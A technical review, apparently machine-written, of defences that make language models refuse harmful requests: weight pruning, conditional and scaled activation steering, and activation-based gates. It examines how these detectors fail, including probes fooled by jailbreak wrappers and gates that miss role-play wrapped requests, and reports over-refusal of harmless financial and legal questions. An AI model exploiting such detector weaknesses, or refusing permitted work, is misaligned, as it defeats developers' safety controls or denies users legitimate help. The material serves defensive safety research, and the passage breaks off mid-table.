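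The reply applies only to pruning. It doesn't guarantee that the search found the best weights to remove, or that the block would survive an attacker who retrains the model. It also may not hold for a conditional defence, because a hook that scales down an MLP or adds a steering vector does something different from zeroing scattered weights across half the model's layers. Someone who builds such a hook would have to repeat the controls with it, including the comparison with randomly chosen places to intervene.

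## Does each category of harm have its own circuit?

B-TAP's main search pools requests about malware, violence, hate speech and other harms into a single ranking of weights. Developers usually write their rules by category, and one company may want to block legal advice that another sells. A defender could disable the components for one category without affecting the others only if the categories don't share components.

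### Pruning for malware and testing on hate speech

Orgad and colleagues tested this by using requests for one kind of harm to find weights, pruning those weights, and measuring the effect on another kind of harm. A language model labelled each AdvBench request with every category it belonged to. To test whether malware weights also matter for privacy violations, for example, they scored weights on requests that involved malware but not privacy. They then pruned those weights and tested the model on privacy requests from HEx-PHI, after removing any that involved malware. A request for malware that steals personal data would appear in neither set. If such requests were included, the overlap alone could make two separate mechanisms look like one.

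The five categories were malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. In all three chat models, pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. For instance, weights found from malware requests also mattered for hate speech and adult content. If each category had its own circuit, pruning for one would have left the others largely unaffected. The test sets were small, with about 30 requests per category before exclusions. The researchers skipped any pairing with fewer than 50 requests for scoring, because pruning from such small sets often damaged the model's general ability.

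They also compared the sets of weights directly, layer by layer, using the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 0 when two sets share nothing and 1 when they are identical. Pairs of harm categories consistently overlapped more than a harm category and TriviaQA did, and the overlap with TriviaQA was close to zero. Even a modest overlap is far above chance for sets this small. Two random sets of 80,000 weights from a model with eight billion would share about one weight.

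TriviaQA is a loose comparison here too. All AdvBench prompts are phrased as commands, as Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SORRY-Bench*, a test of which unsafe requests models refuse. Some of the overlap between harm categories could therefore come from a shared style of request and answer, but B-TAP protects the weights that matter for everyday instructions, which should remove much of this effect.

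The sharing also has limits. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, extended that mechanism to emergent misalignment. The current version drops "unified" from the title and treats harmful content generation and emergent misalignment as distinct problems. Emergent misalignment does have shared weights of its own. Pruning weights found from one topic (bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports) often reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another.

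Harmless answers can also depend on the weights that produce harmful ones. After pruning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The two Qwen models still answered most of them, but the 14-billion-parameter version apologised first in 73.0% of cases and the 32-billion-parameter version in 45.9%. Neither had apologised before pruning. Orgad and colleagues chose this topic because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so harmful and legitimate answers may depend on some of the same weights.

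### Edits that work outside their own category

Steering methods can treat categories of harm separately even if those categories share a circuit. Lee and colleagues built five condition vectors, for crime, hate speech, health, legal and sexual content, so that a gate could open for one category and stay shut for another. Each vector only has to detect the topic of a request. *SafeSteer* (2025) uses a separate steering vector for each category of harm, but different steering vectors can have the same effect, as Joad and colleagues found with their 11 refusal directions.

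Kasliwal and colleagues went further by selecting components and training a weight edit for each of the five categories. They then tested every edit on every category using SORRY-Bench. These are the percentages of unsafe requests that Gemma-3-4B refused:

| Test category (number of prompts) | Unedited | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
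| Crime (180) | 75.6 | 90.6 | 69.4 | 76.1 | 86.1 | 78.9 |
| Hate (80) | 73.8 | 88.8 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 87.5 | 82.5 |
| Health (10) | 0 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Legal (20) | 20 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Sexual (40) | 70.0 | 95.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |

The crime edit raised refusal of legal requests from 20% to 80%, and the sexual edit raised it even further. This counts against the idea that each edit acts on a circuit specific to its category. Kasliwal and colleagues call the effect beneficial transfer, and it may be beneficial for a developer who wants more refusals. With the crime edit, the model still answered nearly 99% of the harmless prompts in a separate test, so the edit didn't simply make it refuse everything. But those prompts were general instructions, so the result doesn't show whether the edit also blocks harmless legal questions.

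Xie and colleagues wrote 10 prompts for each of the benchmark's 44 classes. Kasliwal and colleagues assigned one class to health and two to legal advice, which gives 10 health prompts and 20 legal ones. Each answer therefore changes the health rate by 10 points and the legal rate by 5. The rise from 20% to 80% means 16 refusals instead of 4, which is too large to dismiss as noise. The differences between 80%, 90% and 95% could be noise, because they amount to one to three answers. With 20 prompts, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%.

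The contents of the smallest groups are also somewhat uncertain. Kasliwal and colleagues say their benchmark has 45 classes, and they select classes by number, but their overall percentages match the 440 prompts of the 44-class version. If the numbering differs between versions, the health group, which is a single class, could contain the wrong topic.

The pattern doesn't depend on the two smallest groups. In Gemma-3-4B, the crime edit worked better than the hate edit on hate requests and better than the sexual edit on sexual ones. Across all six models and five categories, the matching edit gave the highest refusal rate in 5 of 30 comparisons and tied for first in two more. If the best edit were random, it would be the matching one about six times in 30. Some edits are stronger overall than others, so a weak edit could still affect its own category more than the others. But a user who wanted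 more refusals in one category would have gained little by choosing the edit made for it.

Transfer also varied widely between models. The crime edit raised refusal of legal requests from 40% to 85% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 40% to 45% in Llama 3.2 1B, and it had no effect in Gemma-3-12B. All five edits lowered Gemma's overall refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, from 62.3% to between 38.0% and 52.5%. Gemma's sexual edit reduced refusal of sexual requests from 72.5% to 27.5%, although it had raised refusal on the researchers' own sexual prompts from 13.6% to 55.6%. An edit can evidently increase refusal of one style of prompt and reduce refusal of another. Kasliwal and colleagues describe generalisation as consistent across model families, which doesn't fit these results.

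### Merging two edits

If the categories had separate circuits, a developer should be able to combine two edits without weakening either. Kasliwal and colleagues combined the sexual and health edits, and both weakened. In Gemma-3-4B, the refusal rate for sexual requests fell from 93.8% with the sexual edit alone to 82.2% with the merged edit, and the rate for health requests fell from 47.2% with the health edit alone to 39.6%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rates fell from 52.0% to 32.6% for sexual requests and from 34.4% to 28.6% for health requests. The researchers attribute the losses to interference where the two circuits overlap.

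Their merging rule offers a simpler explanation. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes that the two edits make to the same component. Where both are non-zero, the rule takes their average. Where only one is non-zero, it halves that one. Both cases amount to

$$\delta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2},$$

because the average of a change and zero is half the change. The merged model therefore receives each edit at half strength everywhere, and both effects could weaken even if the two circuits had no component in common. Comparing the merged model with one that has only the sexual edit, also at half strength, would separate the two explanations. If the merged model refused more sexual requests than that, the health edit would be helping. If it refused fewer, the edits would be interfering with each other.

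### Why health and legal advice do worst

On their own test prompts, Kasliwal and colleagues had much less success blocking health and legal requests than crime requests. They suggest that the unedited models represent the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests less distinctly in these areas, so the search has less to find. Low initial refusal rates can't fully explain the difference. Unedited Gemma-3-4B refused only 8.0% of sexual requests and 4.6% of health requests, but the edits raised refusal to 93.8% for sexual requests and only 47.2% for health.

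The prompts themselves provide a better explanation. Each category takes the same harmless instructions and changes the topic. For example, an instruction to write three adjectives that describe a day becomes a request for three words for plotting a heist (crime), three words on feeling unwell (health) or three terms that define a court verdict (law). Most people would see nothing harmful in the health and legal versions, so a model that answers them isn't failing to recognise danger. A search that compares these two versions with the original instruction will mainly find components that respond to medicine or law.

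The legal edit's results on the two test sets support this. The edited Gemma-3-4B refused 24.4% of the researchers' 500 legal prompts but 18 of the 20 in SORRY-Bench, which were written to be potentially unsafe. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even though the samples differ greatly in size.

Developers also disagree about whether models should refuse such requests. Xie and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that most answered requests for legal advice and only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused them. They treat this as a matter of policy and use narrow classes so that each developer can ignore the classes it considers acceptable. Even "illegal activity" varies by country, since hate speech can be a crime in Germany but is often protected in the United States. It would be surprising if training had given a model a separate circuit for every category in a policy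 that varies between companies and countries.

### Putting the category in the gate

The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, because condition vectors concern how a model recognises a request, the edits by Kasliwal and colleagues concern how it refuses one, and B-TAP concerns how it writes the answer. A model could easily distinguish a malware request from a racist one while using many of the same weights to answer both.

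If different categories of harm share the same weights, the gate should distinguish between categories, and the intervention can be the same for all of them. A company that wanted to block malware but allow adult fiction could disable the shared weights only for malware requests. Permanently pruning those weights would remove them for both. The gate would need to detect harmful intent as well as topic, since a gate that recognised only legal language would block people asking what a verdict is.

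This is an inference from separate experiments, since neither Orgad and colleagues nor Kasliwal and colleagues tested a category gate together with a shared set of disabled weights. Each category may also rely on some weights outside the shared set. A defender would have to measure how much harmful output remains in a category after disabling weights found using data from other categories.

### Whether alignment training creates the separation

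Disabling a shared set of weights is useful to a defender only if the rest of the model keeps working. The chat version of Llama met this condition far better than the base version, and the full series of OLMo 3 7B checkpoints shows more precisely when such a difference appears. The table gives the share of harmfulness that pruning could remove while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by no more than ten points.

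| OLMo 3 7B after | Harmfulness removed, prefilling | Refusal rate before and after pruning, prefilling | Harmfulness removed, prefilling and refusal ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1% | 33% → 8% | Not tested |
| Further pretraining (midtraining) | 54.7% | 45% → 13% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | 50% → 50% | Not tested |
| Training on example answers | 82.4% | 46% → 96% | 38.5% |
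| Training on preferences between answers | 98.0% | 79% → 99% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 87% → 98% | 95.6% |

When a model has been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, much of the reduction in harmful output from pruning comes from refusal. The pruned model refuses or adds warnings almost every time, and disabling refusal as well removes most of the benefit. After preference training, the benefit remains even with refusal disabled. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the model learns to refuse first, and that the deeper separation in the weights develops only later.

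Mistral 7B Instruct fits this account. Its developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. With the same ten-point limit, pruning removed 90.4% of its harmfulness under prefilling, but only 39.7% once refusal was ablated. Across models, larger reductions in harmfulness under prefilling tended to accompany larger increases in refusal (correlation 0.66).

Qwen fits this pattern less well, because its base and chat versions gave similar results. When accuracy was allowed to fall by up to five points, pruning removed 93.5% of the harmfulness in the 14-billion-parameter base model and 96.3% in the chat version. The base model already refused or warned in 48% of cases, and the researchers suspect that its pretraining data contained examples of safe behaviour. This is plausible, but it would mean that the labels "base" and "chat" don't neatly separate models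 with safety training from those without it.

The OLMo result also depends on how much lost accuracy one accepts. The earlier version of the paper expressed the limit as a share of the model's original accuracy, which was about 44%. With refusal ablated and a loss of up to a tenth of that accuracy allowed, or roughly four points, pruning removed 29.2% of the harmfulness after training on example answers, 36.6% after preference training and 29.3% after reinforcement learning. The stages differed substantially only when the limit was raised to a fifth, where pruning removed more than 90% after each of the two later stages and 40.2% after the first. Preference training made harmful output more separable, but in this model removing it still noticeably reduced factual recall.

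These comparisons measure how well harmful output separates from ordinary ability, not whether categories of harm share weights. The earlier version attributes the shared mechanism to alignment training, but its cross-category tests covered only chat models. Malware and hate speech might already share weights in a base model, or safety training might create the overlap by teaching the same refusal for both. Repeating the cross-category tests on the OLMo checkpoints could distinguish between these possibilities.

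## How does the gate decide that a request is harmful?

A gate decides whether to open by computing a number from the model's activations and comparing it with a cut-off. It should open for a malware request, for example, but not for a question about a court verdict. Conditional activation steering (CAST), developed by Lee and colleagues, obtains the number and the cut-off without changing the model's weights. Later gates control the intervention more finely, but they still compare activations with patterns learned from contrasting examples.

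### Contrasting prompts and a condition vector

To build a gate against harmful requests in general, Lee and colleagues started from the 45 categories in the June 2024 version of SORRY-Bench. They had a language model write 90 harmful prompts for each category, 4,050 in all, and paired each prompt with a random Alpaca instruction. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a sexist insult and the harmless one asks for two questions about computer networking. They ran every prompt through the model and averaged its activations over the prompt's tokens to get one point per prompt at each layer.

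Next they subtracted the mean of all the points and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the points vary most. This direction, the first principal component, becomes the condition vector for that layer.

As the paper describes it, this step doesn't use the labels that mark which prompts are harmful. The researchers use those only later, to choose a layer and a threshold. The step therefore works only at layers where harmfulness is the largest difference among the prompts. If the prompts varied more in length than in harmfulness, the first component could reflect length instead, and Lee and colleagues warn that averaging over all tokens may introduce such a bias.

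### From an activation to a yes or no

Let $h$ be the activation for a new prompt and $c$ the condition vector. CAST projects $h$ onto $c$, which means finding the part of $h$ that lies along $c$:

$$p = \frac{h \cdot c}{c \cdot c}\, c.$$

It then computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection, which simplifies to

$$s = \frac{h \cdot p}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert p \rVert} = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert}.$$

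The gate opens if $s$ is greater than a threshold $\theta$.

If an activation has only two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, and the condition vector is $c = (1, 0)$, the projection of $h$ onto $c$ is $(3, 0)$. The activation has length 5, the projection has length 3, and their dot product is 9, so their similarity is $9/(5 \times 3) = 0.6$. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would open. For $h = (1, 4)$, the similarity is about 0.24, so the gate would stay shut.

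Because of the absolute value, $h = (-3, 4)$ also scores 0.6, although it points the opposite way along $c$. CAST measures how closely an activation lines up with the condition vector in either direction, so the vector's sign doesn't matter. This is convenient because principal component analysis leaves the sign arbitrary.

Depending on the layer, harmful prompts may lie closer to the line of $c$ than harmless ones and score higher, or lie farther from it and score lower. This is because Lee and colleagues computed $c$ from centred activations, but the gate uses the raw ones, which still contain the average that centring removed. To handle both cases, they allow the gate to open below the threshold instead of above it.

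Their code also applies the tanh function to each number in the projection, which scales it to between −1 and 1 so that a few very large values can't dominate the comparison. In the two-number example, this shortens the projection from $(3, 0)$ to about $(0.995, 0)$ and leaves the similarity at 0.6.

### Searching for the layer, threshold and direction

A grid search sets the three remaining choices: which layer to read, what threshold to use, and whether the gate opens above or below it. Lee and colleagues record the similarity of every training prompt at every candidate layer, try all the combinations and keep the one with the highest F1 score:

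$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

$TP$ is the number of harmful prompts that open the gate, $FP$ the number of harmless prompts that open it, and $FN$ the number of harmful prompts that don't.

Choosing the threshold by F1 can lead the gate to block more harmless requests. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, one threshold opens the gate for 85 harmful prompts and 3 harmless ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.904. A looser threshold that opens it for 95 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones scores 0.905, so the search would select it even though it blocks five times as many harmless requests. On a real service, where harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, most developers would choose the stricter threshold.

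The settings found this way differ greatly between models. In the small Qwen 1.5 model, the gate reads layer 8 and opens above 0.031. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3 8B, it reads layer 7 and opens below 0.048. In Zephyr, a model based on Mistral 7B, it reads layer 2 and opens above 0.558. A developer therefore has to repeat the search for each model, although Lee and colleagues could replicate most of their experiments in under an hour. They say they searched only the first half of each model's layers, but their table of settings lists layer 15 of 24 for Danube 3.

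### How well CAST separated harmful from harmless

Lee and colleagues tested each model on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, none of them in the training sets. They compared the unmodified model with a version that always received the refusal vector and a version that received it only when the gate opened. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

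| Model | Unmodified | Always steered | Steered through the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
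| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

Constant steering makes most of these models refuse nearly everything, which is the problem Lee and colleagues set out to solve. The gate removes almost all of this over-refusal while keeping most of the refusals of harmful prompts.

The percentages reflect two kinds of failure: a harmful prompt may not open the gate, or the model may answer it despite the steering. Comparing the columns gives a rough estimate of the gate's accuracy. In Hermes, constant steering raised harmful refusals by 78.7 points and gated steering raised them by 64.0. If the prompts that the gate missed were otherwise typical, it opened for about 81% of the harmful prompts. The same calculation gives between 76% and 83% for the other five smaller models, so roughly a fifth of plainly worded harmful requests failed to open the gate. The calculation doesn't work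 for the large Qwen model, which refused slightly more with the gate than under constant steering.

Three features of the test make the results look better than they might on a new set of requests. The language model wrote the training prompts as variations on SORRY-Bench prompts, and 450 is the size of the whole 45-category benchmark, so the test prompts seem to be the originals, worded differently but very close in content. The harmless prompts are also easy to recognize, because hardly any Alpaca instruction sounds dangerous. Finally, Lee and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any expression from a list that includes "illegal", "violence" and "harm", which could easily appear in an answer that complies with a harmful request. This scoring problem affects every column of the table, so it casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the comparison between columns.

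The paper and its appendices include no tests with disguised prompts or any other attack. Lee and colleagues suggest that extra conditions could make a model more robust against harmful prompts, but their evidence concerns undisguised requests.

### Combining conditions and reversing them

A developer can build rules from several condition vectors. To refuse both hate speech and legal requests, the rule is

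$$\text{gate} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{\text{hate}} > \theta_{\text{hate}} \ \text{ or } \ s_{\text{legal}} < \theta_{\text{legal}}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each condition has its own layer and threshold, and its own setting for whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. In Hermes, the hate-speech condition uses layer 7 and opens the gate above 0.029, while the legal condition uses layer 4 and opens it below 0.021. To find the vector for one category, Lee and colleagues contrast 700 prompts from that category with 3,500 from the other four categories and the original harmless instructions. They repeat the 700 prompts five times to balance the sets.

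If any one of several conditions can open the gate, their false alarms add up. Five conditions that each wrongly opened it for 2% of harmless requests could together open it for up to 10% of them. A developer who adds categories would have to make each condition stricter or accept more refusals of harmless requests.

Reversing a comparison makes the gate open for exactly the prompts that previously left it shut. A company that wants a health assistant can use this to refuse everything that doesn't look like a health question, without listing every forbidden topic. The reversed gates also blocked four kinds of request absent from the training data: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. They worked better for a category that differs strongly from the others, such as hate speech, than for legal requests. With a reversed gate, a missed detection leads to a refusal, so if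 the health condition fails to recognise an unusual medical question, the assistant refuses a request it was built to answer.

### Scaling the intervention for each token

CAST's gate is either open or shut, so a prompt just above the threshold gets the full intervention and one just below it gets none. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a dial. Their method, DSAS, assigns every token at every steered layer a strength between 0 and 1. If $t$ is the token's activation and $T(t)$ is the activation after full steering, the model continues with

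$$t' = \big(1 - g(t)\big)\,t + g(t)\,T(t), \qquad g(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot t + b)}}.$$

The function $g$ is a logistic probe whose parameters $\theta$ and $b$ are learned from examples. An output of 0.9 moves the activation nine tenths of the way to its steered version, and an output of 0.05 hardly moves it.

The researchers train one probe per layer to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. Because nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, they train on each sentence's average activation and then apply the probe to single tokens. They acknowledge that the average isn't ideal but expect it to be steadier than guessing a label for each word. Steering in early layers also reduces steering in later ones, because later probes give a lower score to a token that has already been moved away from the toxic pattern.

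Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues illustrate the benefit by steering models away from bananas, which stand in for toxic content. Constant steering also disrupted a story about an old man in a forest, which two of the three steering methods turned into computer code. With DSAS, the models continued the story normally, even at twice the steering strength.

The toxicity experiments compared methods at the setting that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more than 3%. In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, adding a simple steering vector to every token reduced the share of toxic continuations from 29.4% to 14.2%, and scaling the same vector with DSAS reduced it to 9.8%. In Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 18.5% to 4.5% with the simple vector and to 3.5% with DSAS scaling. The advantage over CAST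 was less consistent, since CAST did better in the larger Qwen model than every DSAS variant except the one that scaled this simple vector.

### Gating single dimensions

Even with DSAS, a steered token receives the whole steering vector, scaled up or down. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) argues that many dimensions of the activation are irrelevant to the unwanted behaviour or already have the right values, so changing them only disturbs the model. It adds two gates for each dimension $d$ of the activation.

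The first gate is fixed before the model runs. It uses the AUROC, which here is the probability that dimension $d$ has a higher value in a random toxic example than in a random non-toxic one. A value of 0.5 means that the dimension carries no information about toxicity. By chance alone, with $N_1$ toxic and $N_2$ non-toxic examples, the measured value would vary around 0.5 with standard deviation

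$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_1 + N_2 + 1}{12\,N_1 N_2}}.$$

GAPS keeps a dimension only if its AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than seven of these standard deviations. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC must be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

The other gate runs at every generated token. It treats the values of dimension $d$ in toxic and non-toxic text as two bell curves and asks which curve makes the current value more likely. Suppose the curves have equal widths and centres at 2 and 0. A current value of 1.6 fits the toxic curve better, so the hook steers that dimension. A value of 0.3 fits the non-toxic curve, so the hook leaves it alone. The complete update is

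$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ its strength, $g$ a token-level gate such as DSAS, and the two $m$ terms are lists of zeros and ones from the dimension gates. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying number by number.

With a fixed limit on lost ability, DSAS reduced toxic continuations in Gemma-3 4B from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced them to 0.48%. Fereidouni and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the gate that runs during generation, but which gate helped more depended on the model. When they added the gates to a CAST-style switch in Gemma, the toxic share fell from 3.70% to 2.78% with the fixed gate alone and to 3.06% with the run-time gate alone. In Qwen3 1.7B, the run-time gate worked much better, with a toxic share of 2.16% against 3.20% for the fixed gate.

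These results support finer control for toxic language, where a model should keep writing but in a different tone. They are weaker evidence for using finer control in refusal, because a model either helps with a request for malware or declines it, and a partial refusal is of little use. Neither the DSAS nor the GAPS experiments tested requests that a model should refuse.

### Reading the prompt once or every token

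CAST checks its condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the gate opens, the hook adds the refusal vector at every later step of the answer. A single check takes very little compute and keeps the decision consistent, but the gate can't open later if an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer. DSAS and GAPS score each new token, so they can respond to what the model is writing. Fereidouni and colleagues also rerun CAST's comparison at every token, so their figures for CAST are for a different gate from the original.

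In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) deliberately have the gate decide only once per prompt. They found that tokens generated after a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so a gate that checked every token would keep firing. They expect this would push answers in general towards refusal.

Repeated checks also give a gate more chances to be wrong. If a gate had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each token, it would fire at least once in 39% of harmless 500-token answers. Real scores for neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true rate would be lower, but a gate that reads every token still needs a stricter threshold than one that reads only the prompt. A scaled intervention such as DSAS reduces the damage, since a weak false alarm triggers only a weak intervention. However, *Any-Depth Alignment* found that the harmfulness signal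 grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, which favours reading the answer.

A gate that reads the prompt once must still combine the scores of many tokens. An average works badly when a long harmless text contains one harmful sentence. Suppose nine tokens score −2 and one scores +6. The average is −1.2, and a gate with its threshold at 0 stays shut. Bosco and Srinivasan also tried a weighted average,

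$$s_{\text{pool}} = \sum_t w_t s_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}},$$

where $s_t$ is the harm score of token $t$ and $\tau$ controls how strongly high scores dominate. With $\tau = 1$, the same ten tokens give almost 6, and the gate opens.

A gate can decide once whether a request is harmful, as long as the hook keeps acting throughout the answer. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and several Indian languages. They added the model's harmfulness direction to its activations at layer 10. Doing this in a single pass made a refusal more likely as measured at that layer, but the effect had disappeared by the output. When they added the direction again for every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of the harmless ones. A random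 direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and other models may behave differently.

### Does the gate detect harm or a coming refusal?

A gate may perform well in a test because it detects something that usually accompanies harm, such as the model's tendency to refuse. A gate that relied on this tendency would trigger the intervention mainly for requests the model was about to refuse anyway, and would miss the harmful ones it was about to answer.

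Where a gate reads matters because Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented mainly at the user's last word and refusal at the end of the chat template. Removing the template's closing marker tokens lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B. The models received the whole request in both cases, so part of the refusal must depend on the markers.

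To see what the model represents at each position, the researchers calculated the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{refused}}$, and for harmless requests that it answered, $\mu_{\text{answered}}$. They then scored other requests by

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered}}),$$

where a positive score means that a request is closer to the refused harmful group. The informative cases are those in which the model makes a mistake. At the user's last word, harmful requests that the model answered mostly had positive scores, and harmless ones that it refused mostly had negative scores. At the end of the template the signs were reversed.

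A gate should therefore read at or near the user's last word, where it can detect the harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, which should help gates that have to distinguish malware from hate speech.

CAST averages over the whole prompt, so its condition vector could mix the two signals. But the vector doesn't only predict refusals. Unmodified Hermes refused 19.3% of the harmful prompts and the gated version refused 83.3%, so the gate must have opened for many prompts that the model would otherwise have answered.

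The separation also appears across languages. Kompella and Mahajan compared 100 harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11 of 19, the harmfulness direction in English had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with those in the Indian languages, which averaged 0.95 with one another. The direction that separates refusals from compliance was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. Sarvam-30B sometimes refuses a request in one language but answers it in another. These results suggest that the cause isn't a failure to recognise harm.

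The researchers took one direction from the prompt and the other from the point where the model commits to refusing or complying, so some of the difference between them could come from position rather than meaning. Refused and answered requests also differed somewhat along the harmfulness direction, so the two signals are distinct but somewhat related.

A gate built from English prompts could probably use the same direction in the other languages, but it might need a different threshold. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and a probe was about seven points more accurate in English. A threshold chosen for English could therefore miss harmful requests in Tamil even though the model represents the harm. Kompella and Mahajan didn't build such a gate, so this is untested.

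### When the detector learns the wrapping

Attackers often place a harmful request inside a standard text, or wrapper, meant to make the model comply. If a developer tests a gate on wrapped harmful prompts and plain harmless ones, the gate can get a perfect score just by detecting the wrapper. It would then block any harmless request in the same wrapper.

Bosco and Srinivasan found this happening in their own detectors. They trained linear probes on harmful prompts and on harmless ones worded to sound dangerous, all without wrappers. They then put harmless requests into the wrappers and counted how often the detector fired. Besides two transformers, the models included Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention, and Zamba2, which combines the two designs. In Zamba2, they read the activations at two places.

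| Model | Fired on wrapped harmless prompts, original detector | After training with wrapped examples |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 78% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2 7B, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2 7B, Mamba output | 100% | 100% |

The correction was to train the detector on harmful and harmless prompts, each with and without a wrapper. The wrapper then appears equally often with both labels, so it no longer helps to tell them apart. This eliminated the false alarms in Falcon-Mamba, in both transformers and at Zamba2's attention output, and the detector still fired on every wrapped harmful prompt. The correction failed at Zamba2's Mamba output. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that a linear probe can't separate a wrapped harmless request from a harmful one there, and they don't claim to have a usable detector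 at that location.

Only harmless requests in a suspicious wrapper can show whether the gate detects harm or just the wrapper. The usual measurements would have missed the fault. Both versions of the detector fired on all the wrapped harmful prompts, so retraining barely changed the attack success rate. The original detector didn't fire on plain harmless prompts, so over-refusal on them didn't rise either.

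RWKV-6 seems to have avoided the problem, but in another experiment its detector fired on none of the harmful requests placed in a role-play wrapper, although it fired on all of them without the wrapper. A detector that ignores wrappers around harmless requests can therefore still miss harmful requests inside them.

Choosing better training examples removes one misleading cue at a time. Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether detection depended on wording, by matching harmful and harmless prompts in length and sentence structure. A probe given only these surface features reached an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing, while one given Falcon-Mamba's activations reached 0.99. The second probe must have used something closer to the content of the request. But when the researchers left the hardest category of harm out of the training data and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.78. The detector also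 wrongly flagged 21% of a separate collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

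## What happens once the gate fires?

When the gate fires, the hook changes the model's computation. The kind of change determines whether the user sees a refusal, a safer answer, an answer with gaps, a notice that the answer has stopped, or gibberish. Some methods have no separate gate because their change is designed to be close to zero for ordinary requests.

### Adding a refusal vector

The simplest change, and the one CAST makes, is to add a fixed vector to the activations at chosen layers:

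$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the refusal vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) computes $v$ by averaging the last-token activations for prompts that the model refuses, then subtracting the average for prompts that it answers. The user sees a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that."

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) points out that the model still answers harmful requests if $\alpha$ is too small, and that its general performance suffers if $\alpha$ is too large. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) attributes the drop in performance to a disrupted distribution of activations, meaning that later layers receive vectors unlike those they processed in training.

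The damage can set in abruptly. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared vectors built from different sets of 128 examples, testing each vector at six strengths. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that showed the intended behaviour, followed by the percentage that were degenerate (broken or repetitive).

| Size of $\alpha$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
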